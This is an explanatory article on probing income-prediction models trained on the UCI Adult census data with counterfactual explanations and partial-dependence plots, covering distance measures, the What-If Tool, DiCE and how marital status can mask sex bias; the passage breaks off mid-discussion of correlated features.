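# Using counterfactual explanations and partial-dependence plots to find bias and data faults in income-prediction models

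## Income prediction from census records and two ways of probing it

Counterfactual explanations and partial-dependence plots are two ways to find out what a trained prediction model relies on. Both use only the model's inputs and output. An investigator changes an input, runs the model again and notes how the output changes. A counterfactual explanation states which changes to a person's recorded attributes would change the model's prediction for that person. A partial-dependence plot shows how the model's average output over many people changes as the investigator varies one attribute. Data scientists use both to look for discrimination, programming errors and faults in the training data.

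Much of the teaching material for these techniques uses the same exercise of predicting from a US census record whether a person's income exceeds $50,000. Marital status has a noticeable effect on the models' predictions. This might reflect a real difference in earnings between married and unmarried people, the fact that most of the high earners were men, or a quirk in how the dataset records a couple's income.

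### The Adult dataset

The records come from the March 1994 Current Population Survey, which the US Census Bureau conducts every month among about 60,000 households. Barry Becker of Silicon Graphics extracted them, keeping people over 16 who had some income and some working hours. The machine learning repository of the University of California, Irvine (UCI) published the result in 1996. UCI's *Adult* (1996) lists 48,842 records with 14 attributes each. A fifteenth column records whether income was above $50,000, which is the label, or outcome, that a model learns to predict.

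| Attribute | Content |
|---|---|
| age | 17 to 90 |
| workclass | private, self-employed, federal, state or local government, without pay, never worked |
| fnlwgt | a survey weight, which many researchers discard |
| education, education-num | highest level reached, once in words and once as a number from 1 to 16 |
| marital-status | seven values, listed below |
| occupation | 14 broad groups |
| relationship | six values, listed below |
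| race | White, Black, Asian-Pac-Islander, Amer-Indian-Eskimo, Other |
| sex | Female, Male |
| capital-gain, capital-loss | dollar amounts, mostly zero |
| hours-per-week | 1 to 99 |
| native-country | 41 countries |

*A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) reports 32,650 men and 16,192 women in the census records. About one person in four has the high-income label. Many researchers drop the 3,620 records that lack a value for work class, occupation or native country, which leaves 45,222.

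The marital-status column takes seven values: Married-civ-spouse (married and living with a civilian spouse), Married-AF-spouse (married to a member of the armed forces), Married-spouse-absent, Separated, Divorced, Widowed and Never-married. The relationship column describes a person's place in the household or family and takes six: Husband, Wife, Own-child, Other-relative, Not-in-family and Unmarried. The columns overlap because "Husband" implies that a person is married and male. A model can therefore learn about marriage from either column, and about sex from the relationship column even without the sex column. If an investigator changes only a husband's marital status to Never-married, the record becomes contradictory because the relationship column still lists him as Husband.

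Fairness research, which studies whether models treat groups of people equally, began using the Adult dataset in 2009. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traces the first use to a paper by Calders and colleagues, who chose the dataset partly because it contains sensitive attributes such as sex and race. In 2013, a widely cited paper by Zemel and colleagues used it in work on demographic parity, the condition that groups receive the favourable prediction at equal rates. Fairness software packages then included Adult as a standard example, and by 2021 Ding and colleagues found more than 300 fairness papers that used it. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 558 articles and found that 118 used Adult and 81 used COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending by criminal defendants.

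Both groups of authors criticise the dataset, and Ding and colleagues built replacements for it, but researchers have continued to use it. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) counts 48 studies that rely on it, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses it as one of two main test cases.

One criticism affects how to read any result on this data: the $50,000 threshold is high for 1994, when the median US income was $26,000. According to Ding and colleagues, it sits at the 76th percentile of individual incomes, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. A model that predicted low income for every woman would therefore be right about nine times in ten. Their own logistic regression (a standard linear model) was 92.7% accurate on women and 85% accurate overall, more because of where the threshold sits than because it predicts women's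 incomes well. When they moved the threshold, the measured size of fairness violations changed substantially.

### Scores, thresholds and kinds of model

A model trained on these records returns a score between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly a record points to high income. A score at or above a threshold, usually 0.5, counts as a prediction of high income. *A Walkthrough with UCI Census Data*, from Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) team, describes a 42-year-old with a score of 0.472. Changing the age to 48 raises the score by less than 0.04, to 0.510, but that is enough to change the prediction to high income. Someone with a score of 0.9 could lose 0.3 without any change in prediction, so an investigator needs to look at the scores as well as the predictions.

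That walkthrough uses a linear model, which multiplies each attribute by a fixed weight, adds the products and converts the sum into a score. An extra year of age changes the sum by the same amount and in the same direction for everybody, so the model cannot represent the fall in earnings after retirement. A neural network passes the attributes through several layers of intermediate sums with a nonlinear step after each, so the effect of one attribute can change direction or depend on the others.

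*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) compared a linear model and a neural network on the Adult dataset. In the linear model, the score rose steadily with capital gains. In the neural network, small gains went with a lower score than no gains, and only large gains raised it. The same flexibility lets a neural network learn one effect of marriage for men and another for women. A linear model can do this only if someone supplies a column that combines marriage and sex. Adult's relationship column comes close to being one because its values include husband and wife.

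### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactual explanations as a way for a company to explain an automated refusal to the person affected without disclosing how its model works. In the paper's example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 and explains that it would have granted the loan if the applicant's income had been £45,000 and all other recorded facts had been the same.

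Many changes might secure the loan, and the authors look for the smallest. Write *x* for the person's record, *x′* for the altered record, *f*(*x′*) for the model's score on it, *y′* for the score one would like to see, and *d* for a measure of distance between records. The counterfactual is then the solution of

$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

The squared term penalizes missing the target score, and the distance term penalizes moving away from the person's record. Since λ may grow without limit, so may the penalty for any record that misses the target. The formula therefore picks the record closest to *x* among all those that reach the target. In practice, the method solves for *x′*, then raises λ and solves again until the score is close enough to *y′*. It repeats this from several random starting points, because the search can get stuck at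 a solution that is best only among nearby records. The different solutions can serve as alternative explanations for the same person.

Everything hangs on *d*, since "smallest change" means nothing until someone decides how many years of age equal an hour of weekly work. The authors suggest

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of attribute *k* from its own median. Dividing by it puts attributes with different units on a common scale. Summing plain differences, rather than squared ones, tends to give solutions that change a few attributes and leave the others alone, and those are easier to read.

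This distance does not work on Adult without changes. About 90% of the capital-gain values are zero, so the column's MAD, which the formula divides by, is also zero. Most of the other columns hold categories, such as Divorced and Widowed, that have no numerical distance between them. Wachter and colleagues had a similar problem with law-school records, where race was coded as 0 or 1 but their search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. They ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, then kept the closer solution.

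A simpler way around the problem is to search among real people. The nearest counterfactual is the most similar record in the dataset that received the other prediction. It cannot be a never-married husband unless the survey contains one. However, the most similar real person may differ in several attributes at once, so the comparison does not isolate any of them. Wexler and colleagues use this version, and they warn that "counterfactual" has another meaning in the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A causal counterfactual concerns what would have happened to a person had one fact about them been different, including the consequences of that difference. Editing a cell in a table leaves out those consequences. If a person's marital status is changed to "married", their job, hours and household stay the same in the data.

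A counterfactual can show that a prediction depends on an attribute, but not that it is independent of one. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a person's treatment depends on race if the smallest change that flips the prediction includes race. When that change doesn't include race, the prediction may still depend on it, because a counterfactual shows only some of the dependencies behind a decision. Similarly, if adding six years to an unmarried person's age flips the prediction, changing their marital status to married might also flip it.

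### Partial-dependence plots

A partial-dependence plot starts from an attribute instead of a person. The investigator picks a value *v*, writes it into that attribute for everyone in the dataset, leaves the rest of each record unchanged, and averages the model's scores:

$$PD(v)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\bigl(v,\ x_{i,\text{rest}}\bigr)$$

Here *n* is the number of people, and *x* with the subscript "*i*, rest" is person *i*'s record without the attribute being plotted. Repeating the calculation for each value of the attribute gives the plot, which is a curve for a number such as age and a row of bars for a category such as marital status. For example, if three invented people score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 when their marital status is set to Married-civ-spouse, and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 when it is set to Never-married, the bar heights are the average scores, 0.5 and 0.2.

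The same calculation for one person, without the averaging, gives an individual curve, also called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. Among the three invented people, switching from married to never married lowers the prediction by 0.5 for one and by only 0.1 for another. The average drop of 0.3 hides this spread. Google PAIR's *Visualize Partial Dependence Plots* explains how to draw both individual and averaged curves, which it calls datapoint-specific and global plots.

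A partial-dependence plot differs from a comparison of groups, though the two are easy to confuse. In Google PAIR's walkthrough, the model's predictions for people with the value Married-civ-spouse were split more evenly between high and low income than for any other group, and predictions for the other groups were mostly low. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of marital status, because married people in the data also differ from never-married people in age and much else. A partial-dependence plot changes only marital status and keeps every other column at its recorded value, so it comes closer to showing how the model uses marital status. However, it also scores many people who could not exist, such as people recorded as both never-married and husbands.

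### The What-If Tool

Google put both techniques into one program, the What-If Tool. Wexler (2018), in *The What-If Tool*, announced it on 11 September 2018 as an addition to TensorBoard, the visual dashboard for Google's machine learning library TensorFlow. Users can load a model and a dataset, select a person, edit any attribute and rerun the model without writing code. They can also display the nearest counterfactual beside the selected record and draw partial-dependence plots. In the launch demonstration, which used the Adult dataset, the model gave one person a 73% chance of high income, and the nearest counterfactual differed only in occupation and, slightly, in age.

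The What-If Tool is still available for download in 2026, but its development has nearly stopped. RepositoryStats, a site that tracks open-source projects, dates the latest release, version 1.8.1, to 12 October 2021. PyPI's *witwidget*, the download page for the notebook version, still listed that release as current in November 2026. The release notes for TensorBoard 2.13 list the tool's plug-in as "unsupported" and direct users to its successor, the Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT). A newcomer could easily miss this because TensorFlow's *Model Understanding with the What-If Tool Dashboard* still described the old program in June 2026 without noting that support had ended.

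LIT is an imperfect replacement for the What-If Tool in work on census records. It began as a tool for language models. Version 0.4 added partial-dependence plots for tabular data and a generator of small changes that flip a prediction, but the newer versions in Google PAIR's *Releases* mostly concern language models and prompt debugging. LIT's website, Google PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool*, calls the support for tabular data preliminary and refers people with general-purpose models to the What-If Tool, although TensorBoard directs What-If Tool users to LIT.

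Other programs now offer parts of the same functionality. DiCE, a library for generating counterfactuals, uses Adult as the opening example in InterpretML's *Quick introduction to generating counterfactual explanations using DiCE*. The commercial package MATLAB added a function for generating counterfactuals in R2026a, according to MathWorks' *counterfactuals* page. Neither technique requires these programs. For example, anyone who can run the model on an edited table can compute a partial-dependence plot in a few lines of code.

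### Four meanings of a marital status effect

If one of these probes shows that the model scores the same person higher as Married-civ-spouse than as Never-married, the model uses marital status. This could be true in four different situations.

The effect may be a real pattern in the population. Perhaps married people in 1994 did earn more than unmarried people of the same age, education and working hours. If so, learning the pattern makes the model's predictions more accurate, and the investigator has not found a fault in the data. People may still object to using the pattern in a particular decision.

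Marital status may also be a proxy for sex, carrying information about sex into the prediction. Le Quy and colleagues give the better-known example of postal codes that stand in for race. They also examined KDD Census-Income, a larger dataset from the same survey programme, and found about five men for every woman among the high earners who lived with a civilian spouse. A model trained on such data without the sex column can still rank men above women by using marital status.

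A third possibility is unequal treatment by marital status. If a lender used the score, two applicants alike in everything else could get different answers because one is married. People could object to this even if sex played no part. Deepak and Abraham, in a fairness paper that Le Quy and colleagues mention, treat marital status as a protected attribute in its own right. Such treatment may still be lawful, because a lender may have a justification that the law accepts, as Wachter and colleagues point out about protected attributes generally.

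Finally, the effect may be a data artefact, a pattern that comes from how the records were collected, selected or labelled. Adult's documentation suggests that the label may rest on adjusted gross income, a figure computed for US income tax that covers both spouses when a couple files jointly. A married person with modest earnings could then be labelled high-income because of a spouse's salary.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and a partial-dependence plot could look the same under any of them because it uses only the model and the records. Further information is needed to tell them apart. If the label counted only a person's own income, an artefact would shrink but a real pattern would remain. Separate comparisons among men and among women would help test the proxy explanation. Unequal treatment depends on how the prediction is used. The right repair also depends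 on the diagnosis. If spouses' salaries produced the effect, lowering the threshold for unmarried people would even out the predictions, but the model would still learn from a label that measures the wrong income.

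## Finding and reading counterfactuals for one person

To inspect one prediction, an investigator combines hand edits with a search for the nearest counterfactual. The usual order is:

1. Choose a person whose score lies close to the threshold.
2. Change one attribute, rerun the model, and write down the old and new scores.
3. Restore the record and find the person's nearest counterfactual.
4. Compare the two records, then copy the differences into the original record one at a time, rerunning the model after each.
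5. Repeat for other people, including some whose scores lie far from the threshold.

In Google PAIR's walkthrough, adding six years to the 42-year-old's age raised the score from 0.472 to 0.510. At that rate, five years would be enough to pass 0.5. The nearest counterfactual is slightly older and has a different occupation, but matches in every other attribute. Step 4 tests these two differences separately. If changing only the occupation flips the prediction, the age difference is incidental.

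Flips near the threshold are easy to find but weak evidence, because a small change in the model's sum can cause them. A linear model usually converts its sum *s* into a score with the logistic function, 1/(1+e^(−s)), so a score of 0.5 corresponds to a sum of zero. The 42-year-old's sum is −0.11, and six more years add 0.15, which is enough to flip the prediction. Someone with a score of 0.2 has a sum of −1.39 and would need about 55 more years, so the same attribute would practically never flip that person's prediction, even though its weight is the same.

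### How the What-If Tool measures similarity

To find the nearest counterfactual, Wexler and colleagues compare two records one attribute at a time. For a number such as age, they divide the difference between the two people by the attribute's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread. For a category such as occupation, the distance is zero if both people have the same value. If they have different values, it is the probability that two people picked at random from the dataset would share one. With σ for the standard deviation of attribute *k* and *p* for the share of people who have value *v*, the distance between records *x* and *z* on that attribute is

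$$d_k(x,z)=\begin{cases}|x_k-z_k|/\sigma_k & \text{if } k \text{ is a number}\\ 0 & \text{if } k \text{ is a category and } x_k=z_k\\ \sum_v p_{k,v}^2 & \text{if } k \text{ is a category and } x_k\neq z_k\end{cases}$$

By default, the tool adds up these distances, which gives the L1 distance. Users can switch to the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of their squares. Wexler and colleagues chose L1 as the default because non-experts find it more intuitive, and added L2 because early users asked for it.

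Published counts are enough to calculate how much a difference in an attribute adds to the distance between two people. YData (2024), a maker of data-profiling software, lists 21,790 men and 10,771 women among the 32,561 records in Adult's training portion. A difference in sex therefore adds 0.557, the probability that two people picked at random have the same sex (0.669² + 0.331²). The same calculation gives the following distances for other attributes, each shown with the age difference that would add as much.

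| Difference between the two records | Cost (L1) | Equivalent in years of age |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | about 0.10 | 1.4 |
| Relationship | 0.268 | 3.7 |
| Marital status | 0.340 | 4.6 |
| Sex | 0.557 | 7.6 |
| Marital status and relationship together | 0.608 | 8.3 |
| Race | 0.740 | 10.1 |
| Ten hours of weekly work | 0.810 | 11.0 |
| High-school diploma against bachelor's degree | 1.745 | 23.8 |

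The tool calculates its costs from whichever records the user loads, so they will differ slightly from these.

Education adds so much to the distance partly because Adult lists it twice. The difference between a high-school diploma and a bachelor's degree adds 1.555 in the numerical column, where it is four steps, and another 0.190 in the text column. If an investigator loaded only the text column, the same difference would add only 0.190, less than a three-year age gap does. Marital status also overlaps with another column. A never-married person and a married one usually differ in the relationship column too, which raises the distance between them from 0.340 to 0.608. The survey weight should not be in the table. Its standard deviation is about 105,550, so two otherwise identical people whose weights differ by that much would be further apart than two people of different races.

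### Why race and sex seldom appear in the nearest counterfactual

This formula adds the most distance for a mismatch in a column where nearly everyone has the same value. About 85% of the training records are of White people, so a difference in race adds a lot of distance.

Suppose the model predicts low income for a woman and high income for two people who resemble her. One is a man who matches her in everything but sex, at a distance of 0.557. The other is a woman seven years older, at a distance of 0.513. The tool will display the older woman because she is closer, even if the model gives enormous weight to sex. A record's score determines only whether it qualifies as a counterfactual, not how it ranks. Similarly, someone ten years older (0.733) ranks ahead of an otherwise identical person of another race (0.740). For a White person, there are also few such matches of another race to find.

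Switching between L1 and L2 can change which attribute the investigator sees. For example, an investigator might compare a never-married woman who lives outside a family with a man who differs from her only in sex and a wife who differs from her only in marital status and relationship. The man is closer by L1 (0.557 against 0.608), which would point to sex. The wife is closer by L2 (0.433 against 0.557), which would point to marriage. L2 reverses the order because squaring favours several small differences over one large one.

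Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that counterfactual explanations assume the distribution of the training data is enough to put different attributes on a common scale. But the share of White people in a survey has no bearing on how much a difference in race should count when someone is looking for discrimination.

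The walkthrough's result therefore reveals little about marital status. Changing occupation and adding one extra year gives a distance of about 0.17. With three extra years instead of one, the distance would be about 0.32, still less than the 0.340 for changing marital status alone. A model that relied heavily on marriage could therefore have produced the same nearest counterfactual.

### Testing marital status by hand

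A hand edit needs no distance formula because the investigator chooses what to change. For a never-married man outside a family, a useful test has four runs: the original record, the record with marital status set to Married-civ-spouse, the record with relationship set to Husband, and the record with both changes. The fourth record describes a possible person, and running it gives the combined effect. The second and third records are contradictory, but they help to show which column the model uses. If the model relies mainly on the relationship column for information about marriage, its prediction will barely change when only marital status is edited, and an investigator who tried only that edit would wrongly conclude that marriage doesn't affect the prediction.

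The test should also run in the other direction, by changing a husband with a high-income prediction to Never-married and Not-in-family and checking whether the prediction stays high.

Hand edits test only the changes an investigator thinks of. Wexler and colleagues describe a person with a capital gain of $3,411 to whom a neural network gave a score of 0.336. When they raised the gain to $20,000, the score rose to 0.991, as expected. However, this person's nearest counterfactual had a capital gain of $0, a slightly lower age and longer working hours. Few people would think of lowering someone's capital gain to get a high-income prediction, but this real record suggested the idea, and the model's capital-gain curve then supported it.

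### What a similar real person can show

A nearest counterfactual differs from the person in several attributes at once, and it may be married simply because most people with high-income predictions are. In *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning*, Samoilescu, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021) print 40 Adult records with their counterfactuals. Of the 20 people with high-income predictions, 19 are married, compared with 7 of the 20 with low-income predictions. An unmarried person's nearest counterfactual comes from the high-income group, so it could well be married even if the model ignored marriage.

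Sometimes the data contain no suitable person. Samoilescu and colleagues tested a nearest-record method on Adult, keeping marital status, relationship, race and sex fixed and allowing age only to rise. The method succeeded for 91% of people. It always succeeded on the four other datasets, where they froze none of these attributes.

### Generated counterfactuals

A program can also construct a record that nobody in the survey had. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE, which searches for *k* counterfactuals at once, *c*₁ to *c*ₖ, by minimizing

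$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{yloss}\bigl(f(c_i),y\bigr)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\det(K),\qquad K_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\mathrm{dist}(c_i,c_j)}$$

The first term penalizes records that miss the desired prediction *y*. It falls to zero at a score of about 0.73, so DiCE pushes scores somewhat past the threshold. The second term keeps the counterfactuals close to the original person *x*. The third rewards variety. For two counterfactuals a distance *d* apart, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1+*d*)², which is 0 if they are identical and 0.75 if *d* is 1. The DiCE paper uses λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1, chosen after trying different values.

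DiCE assigns the same distance to every change of category, whether in race, occupation or marital status. Mothilal and colleagues, citing the What-If Tool, rejected distances that depend on how common each value is, because a value's frequency is a poor guide to how hard it is to attain. A new degree, for example, is hard to obtain however many people hold one. Equal distances also help an investigator, because a change of race no longer counts seven times as much as a change of occupation.

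The paper's example from the Adult dataset is a 22-year-old single White woman with a low-income prediction. DiCE returned four counterfactuals for her, none of which change her race. A dash means no change.

| | Hours | Education | Occupation | Work class | Age | Marital status | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45 | High school | Service | Private | 22 | Single | Female |
| A | – | Master's | – | – | 65 | Married | Male |
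| B | – | Doctorate | – | Self-employed | 34 | – | – |
| C | 33 | – | White-collar | – | 47 | Married | – |
| D | 57 | Professional school | – | – | – | Married | – |

Three of the four counterfactuals include marriage. Mothilal and colleagues attribute this to correlations in the dataset, where married people have higher incomes. The repetition is a good reason to suspect that the model uses marital status, especially as the variety term discourages repetition. It is not proof, because Counterfactual B reaches a high-income prediction without marriage, and each of the others changes at least two attributes besides marital status.

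This can be tested by setting marital status back to Single in A, C and D and rerunning the model. If the prediction for a counterfactual returns to low income, the change in marital status was necessary. DiCE does something similar for numerical features, undoing small changes as long as the prediction holds, but it doesn't do this for categorical features. An unnecessary change of marital status or sex can therefore remain in its output.

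Samoilescu and colleagues used reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) to train a second network that turns any record into a counterfactual in one pass. The network earns the reward when the altered record receives the desired prediction. Penalties discourage large changes and records unlike those in the training data. Because they kept marital status fixed, none of their counterfactuals could change a person from unmarried to married.

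In all 20 printed examples that change the prediction from low to high income, the method raises the capital gain. The seven married people end up with gains between $5,744 and $6,383, and the 13 others with gains between $7,745 and $9,586. This suggests that the model requires a larger capital gain to predict high income for people who are not married, even though none of these examples changes marital status. The finding is tentative because these are only a few printed examples and the method does not guarantee the smallest sufficient gain. An investigator could check it by raising the capital gain of married and unmarried people in small steps until each prediction changes.

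The same paper compares methods on Adult, averaging its results over five classifiers. A lower distance means smaller changes, and a lower gap means the counterfactuals look more like real people with high-income predictions.

| Method | Predictions successfully flipped | Distance, categories | Distance, numbers | Gap from real records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest real record | 91.0% | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.013 |
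| DiCE, random search | 99.9% | 0.05 | 1.76 | 0.148 |
| DiCE, genetic search | 33.9% | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.034 |
| Samoilescu and colleagues | 98.6% | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.043 |

The two DiCE rows come from the same program with different search settings. Random search changes few categories but changes numerical values by a lot, so an investigator using it would see fewer changes to categories such as marital status. Genetic search fails for two people in three. Its numerical distance is small partly because the distances cover only successful counterfactuals, which leaves out the people whose predictions are hardest to flip.

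### Many correct answers for one person

Every counterfactual that a working method returns for a person is correct in the sense that it would flip the prediction. Fourteen attributes can be changed in 16,383 combinations, many of which allow a range of new values. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, a 2020 paper, notes that the number of counterfactual explanations may grow exponentially with the number of attributes, but argues that this is not a serious problem because a program can sort them by relevance. Wachter and colleagues see an advantage in having several different counterfactuals, since they are often more informative than the closest one alone.

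One problem is that somebody chooses which counterfactuals to show. A company could show the 22-year-old woman only counterfactual B, in which she is 34, self-employed and has a doctorate. That explanation would be accurate but wouldn't mention marital status or sex.

Counterfactuals also vary with the choice of model, because two equally accurate models can draw the boundary between high and low income in different places. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Multiplicity and Their Use in Computational Argumentation* (2025) points out that it is then unclear which counterfactual to give. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) addresses the same problem for tabular datasets such as Adult. An investigator can roughly estimate this variation by training the model several times from different random starting points and repeating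 the marital status edit on each version. An effect that appears in only one version is specific to that version and is weak evidence about the data.

*CONFEX* (2025) uses three measures of whether counterfactuals are realistic and stable. Plausibility is how well a counterfactual fits among the observed records. Sensitivity is how much the counterfactual changes after a small change to the original person's data, and stability is whether the prediction holds after small changes to the counterfactual. The last two are easy to check by hand. In the walkthrough's case, an investigator could set the age to 43 and see whether the nearest counterfactual stays the same, then slightly change that counterfactual's age or hours and see whether the model still predicts a high income.

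*PAR* (2026), a method tested on Adult and two credit datasets, finds that more plausible counterfactuals often lie further from the original person. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) changes how a model learns so that its counterfactuals become more plausible. It improved plausibility by around 10% on three other tabular datasets but had no significant effect on Adult, possibly because so many of Adult's attributes are categorical.

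Aiming for plausibility alone can also mislead a search for bias. Most people with high-income predictions are married, so a method that favours typical high-income records may change a person's marital status to married even when the prediction would change without it. The investigator can again check this by restoring the original marital status and rerunning the model.

### How "actionable" changes can hide a bias

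Much of the research on counterfactuals aims to help people who have received an unfavourable decision. Telling a rejected applicant to change race or become younger is useless, so these methods allow only actionable changes, meaning those a person could make. DiCE lets users set a permitted range for each attribute or list the attributes that may change. Samoilescu and colleagues give marital status as an example of an attribute that an actionable counterfactual should not change.

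An investigator looking for discrimination needs to let race, sex and marital status vary, because counterfactuals can't change frozen features, however much the model relies on them. In an example from the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, one counterfactual changes only an African-American defendant's race, to Caucasian, and the model no longer predicts reoffending. The defendant can't act on this, but Mothilal and colleagues note that it raises questions about racial bias in the model.

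Filters that remove unrealistic advice carry a similar risk. Mothilal and colleagues found that over a third of the counterfactuals that changed a person's education were infeasible, mostly because they added a degree without increasing the person's age. They proposed filtering out such cases with rules about cause and effect, and presented the filter as a way to handle odd suggestions such as getting married for a higher income. This makes sense for the applicant, but an investigator who filtered out the marriages would also lose the clue that the model relies on marital status.

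*PreCoF* (Goethals, Martens and Calders, 2023) describes two tests that require the counterfactual search to be free to change protected attributes. Sokol and colleagues proposed treating an unfavourable prediction as unfair if at least one of the person's counterfactuals changes a protected attribute. *PreCoF* uses this approach to detect direct use of such an attribute. By itself, the test can raise false alarms. Counterfactual A changes the woman's sex, but also her age, education and marital status, so the prediction might have flipped without the change of sex. Setting sex back to Female while keeping the other changes would show whether it does.

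The other test comes from CERTIFAI, a fairness tool. It measures the distance to a person's closest counterfactual with the protected attributes frozen, then again with them free to change. If the distance falls, changing a protected attribute makes the favourable prediction easier to reach, and the person has grounds to complain. The test can miss a bias when changing the protected attribute adds a lot of distance. Suppose a woman could get a high-income prediction either by being seven years older or by being a man, and the What-If Tool's distances for these changes are 0.513 and 0.557. Her shortest distance would be 0.513 in both runs, so the test would find no bias, even though changing her sex alone flips the prediction.

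Someone who has to rely on another person's software should therefore ask for several varied counterfactuals per person, with sex, race, marital status and relationship free to change and penalized no more than other categories. The exact number may matter little. Mothilal and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only a person and their counterfactuals. As they added counterfactuals, it quickly got better at imitating the original model near that person, and they suggest that two may be enough for a reasonable idea of how the model behaves there. The variety setting also seems to have little effect on which attributes rank as important. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) changed it and found that DiCE's rankings stayed almost the same, with correlations above 0.96. Any one person's counterfactuals may still vary, so the request should also include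 the scores, the penalty settings and permission to rerun the model on edited records.

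## Drawing partial-dependence plots and reading them safely

A partial-dependence plot covers the whole range of an attribute and can cover everyone in the dataset, whereas a counterfactual concerns one person and one change of prediction. The plot is therefore better for checking whether marital status has a general effect, but it is easier to misread because most of the records used to compute it are invented.

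For a numeric attribute such as age, the What-If Tool draws one person's curve in four steps, which Wexler and colleagues describe:

1. Find the lowest and highest ages in the loaded records.
2. Take ten evenly spaced ages, including those two.
3. Copy the person's record ten times and write one of the ages into each copy, leaving the other columns alone.
4. Run the model on the copies and plot the ten scores against age, joined by a line.

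For a categorical feature such as marital status, the tool copies the record once for each of the most common values and draws the scores as columns, so a rare value such as Married-AF-spouse may be missing. The global plot repeats this for every loaded record and averages the scores at each value. On the full Adult dataset, one curve for age takes 488,420 model runs (10 × 48,842), so it can be slow to appear.

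Ten points can miss a good deal, as the spacing on Adult's numeric columns shows.

| Attribute | Range | Gap between points | What the gap can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| age | 17 to 90 | 8.1 years | the exact age at which the score peaks |
| education-num | 1 to 16 | 1.7 levels | which degree brings a jump |
| hours-per-week | 1 to 99 | 10.9 hours | a step at 40 hours, since the nearest points are 33.7 and 44.6 |
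| capital-gain | 0 to about 100,000 | about $11,100 | everything that happens to small gains |

Evenly spaced points also don't reflect how the records are distributed. On capital gains, the first point covers the 90% of records with a gain of zero, and the other nine cover the remaining 10%. Google PAIR explains that users can set the range in the tool. A range of $0 to $9,000 would put the points $1,000 apart.

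### The dip in the capital-gain curve

A partial-dependence curve can help explain an odd counterfactual. Wexler and colleagues published a comparison of a neural network and a linear model on 500 test records from the census data. The neural network's score falls as capital gain increases from zero to about $3,000 and rises above that, while the linear model's score has no such dip.

The person whose gain they raised from $3,411 to $20,000 was close to the bottom of that dip. The curve rises in both directions from there, so it makes sense that the larger gain flipped the prediction even though the nearest counterfactual had a gain of zero. That counterfactual also differed in age and working hours, so it could not show by itself that the lower gain mattered. An individual curve can show this because it changes only the gain.

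Apart from the many zeros, the capital gains in the data are either very low or very high. Google PAIR suggests the dip may occur because the network learned to treat zero as a special value that carries no information, a small gain as a sign of low income, and a large gain as a sign of high income. A linear model can't make that distinction. Whether the dip is a fault depends on what the model is for and where the capital-gain figures come from.

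On the full dataset, the default settings would probably have missed the dip, because they put points at $0 and $11,100 with nothing between them. The published curve must have had closer points, either because someone narrowed the range or because the 500 loaded records contained no very large gain. If the largest gain among them was $27,000, for example, the second point would fall at $3,000. A curve's lowest point can only be at a value the tool tried, so "about $3,000" is a rough figure.

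### Unmarried husbands

The main fault of partial-dependence plots is that they average over records that could not exist. In the Adult dataset, this matters most for marital status, which overlaps with the relationship column.

A hypothetical logistic model adds 1.2 to its sum, or logit, for "married" and another 1.2 for "husband". One person with both values has a logit of 0.6, which gives a score of 0.65.

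| Record | Logit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Married, husband | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| Never married, still listed as husband | −0.6 | 0.35 |
| Never married, not in a family | −1.8 | 0.14 |

Changing only this husband's marital status to unmarried lowers his score by 0.29. In these records, an unmarried man would also not be listed as a husband, and changing both columns lowers the score by 0.50. The plot for marital status uses the 0.29 figure, which comes from a record that lists him as both unmarried and a husband.

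Averaging over a group doesn't fix this. Suppose half the group are husbands like him, and the other half are never-married men outside a family who match him in everything else. The bar for "married" is the average of 0.65 for the husbands and 0.35 for the single men, whose records now list them as married but still not in a family, which gives 0.50. The bar for "never married" is the average of 0.35 for the husbands and 0.14 for the single men, or about 0.25. The plot therefore shows an effect of 0.25, half the true difference between a married husband and a single man. Half of the scores behind each bar also come from contradictory records.

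How much the plot understates the effect depends on how the model divided the weight between the columns. If it had put all 2.4 on "husband" and nothing on "married", every real person in this group would get the same score as before, but the plot for marital status would be flat.

### Why flexible models are less predictable

The logistic model at least subtracts the same 1.2 for an unmarried husband as for anybody else. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) proves that for an ordinary linear model, the partial-dependence plot is a straight line whose slope is the attribute's weight, however strongly the attributes are correlated. In the invented example, the plot correctly shows the effect of the marital-status column and is misleading only if someone reads it as the effect of marriage.

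They object to using such plots when the model is flexible and the attributes depend on one another. Neither condition causes the problem alone, but the two often occur together. In their example, a model includes both pregnancy and gender. Shuffling the pregnancy column to test its importance makes the model score pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The training data contains no pregnant men, so the result depends on how the model extrapolates to cases it has no data for.

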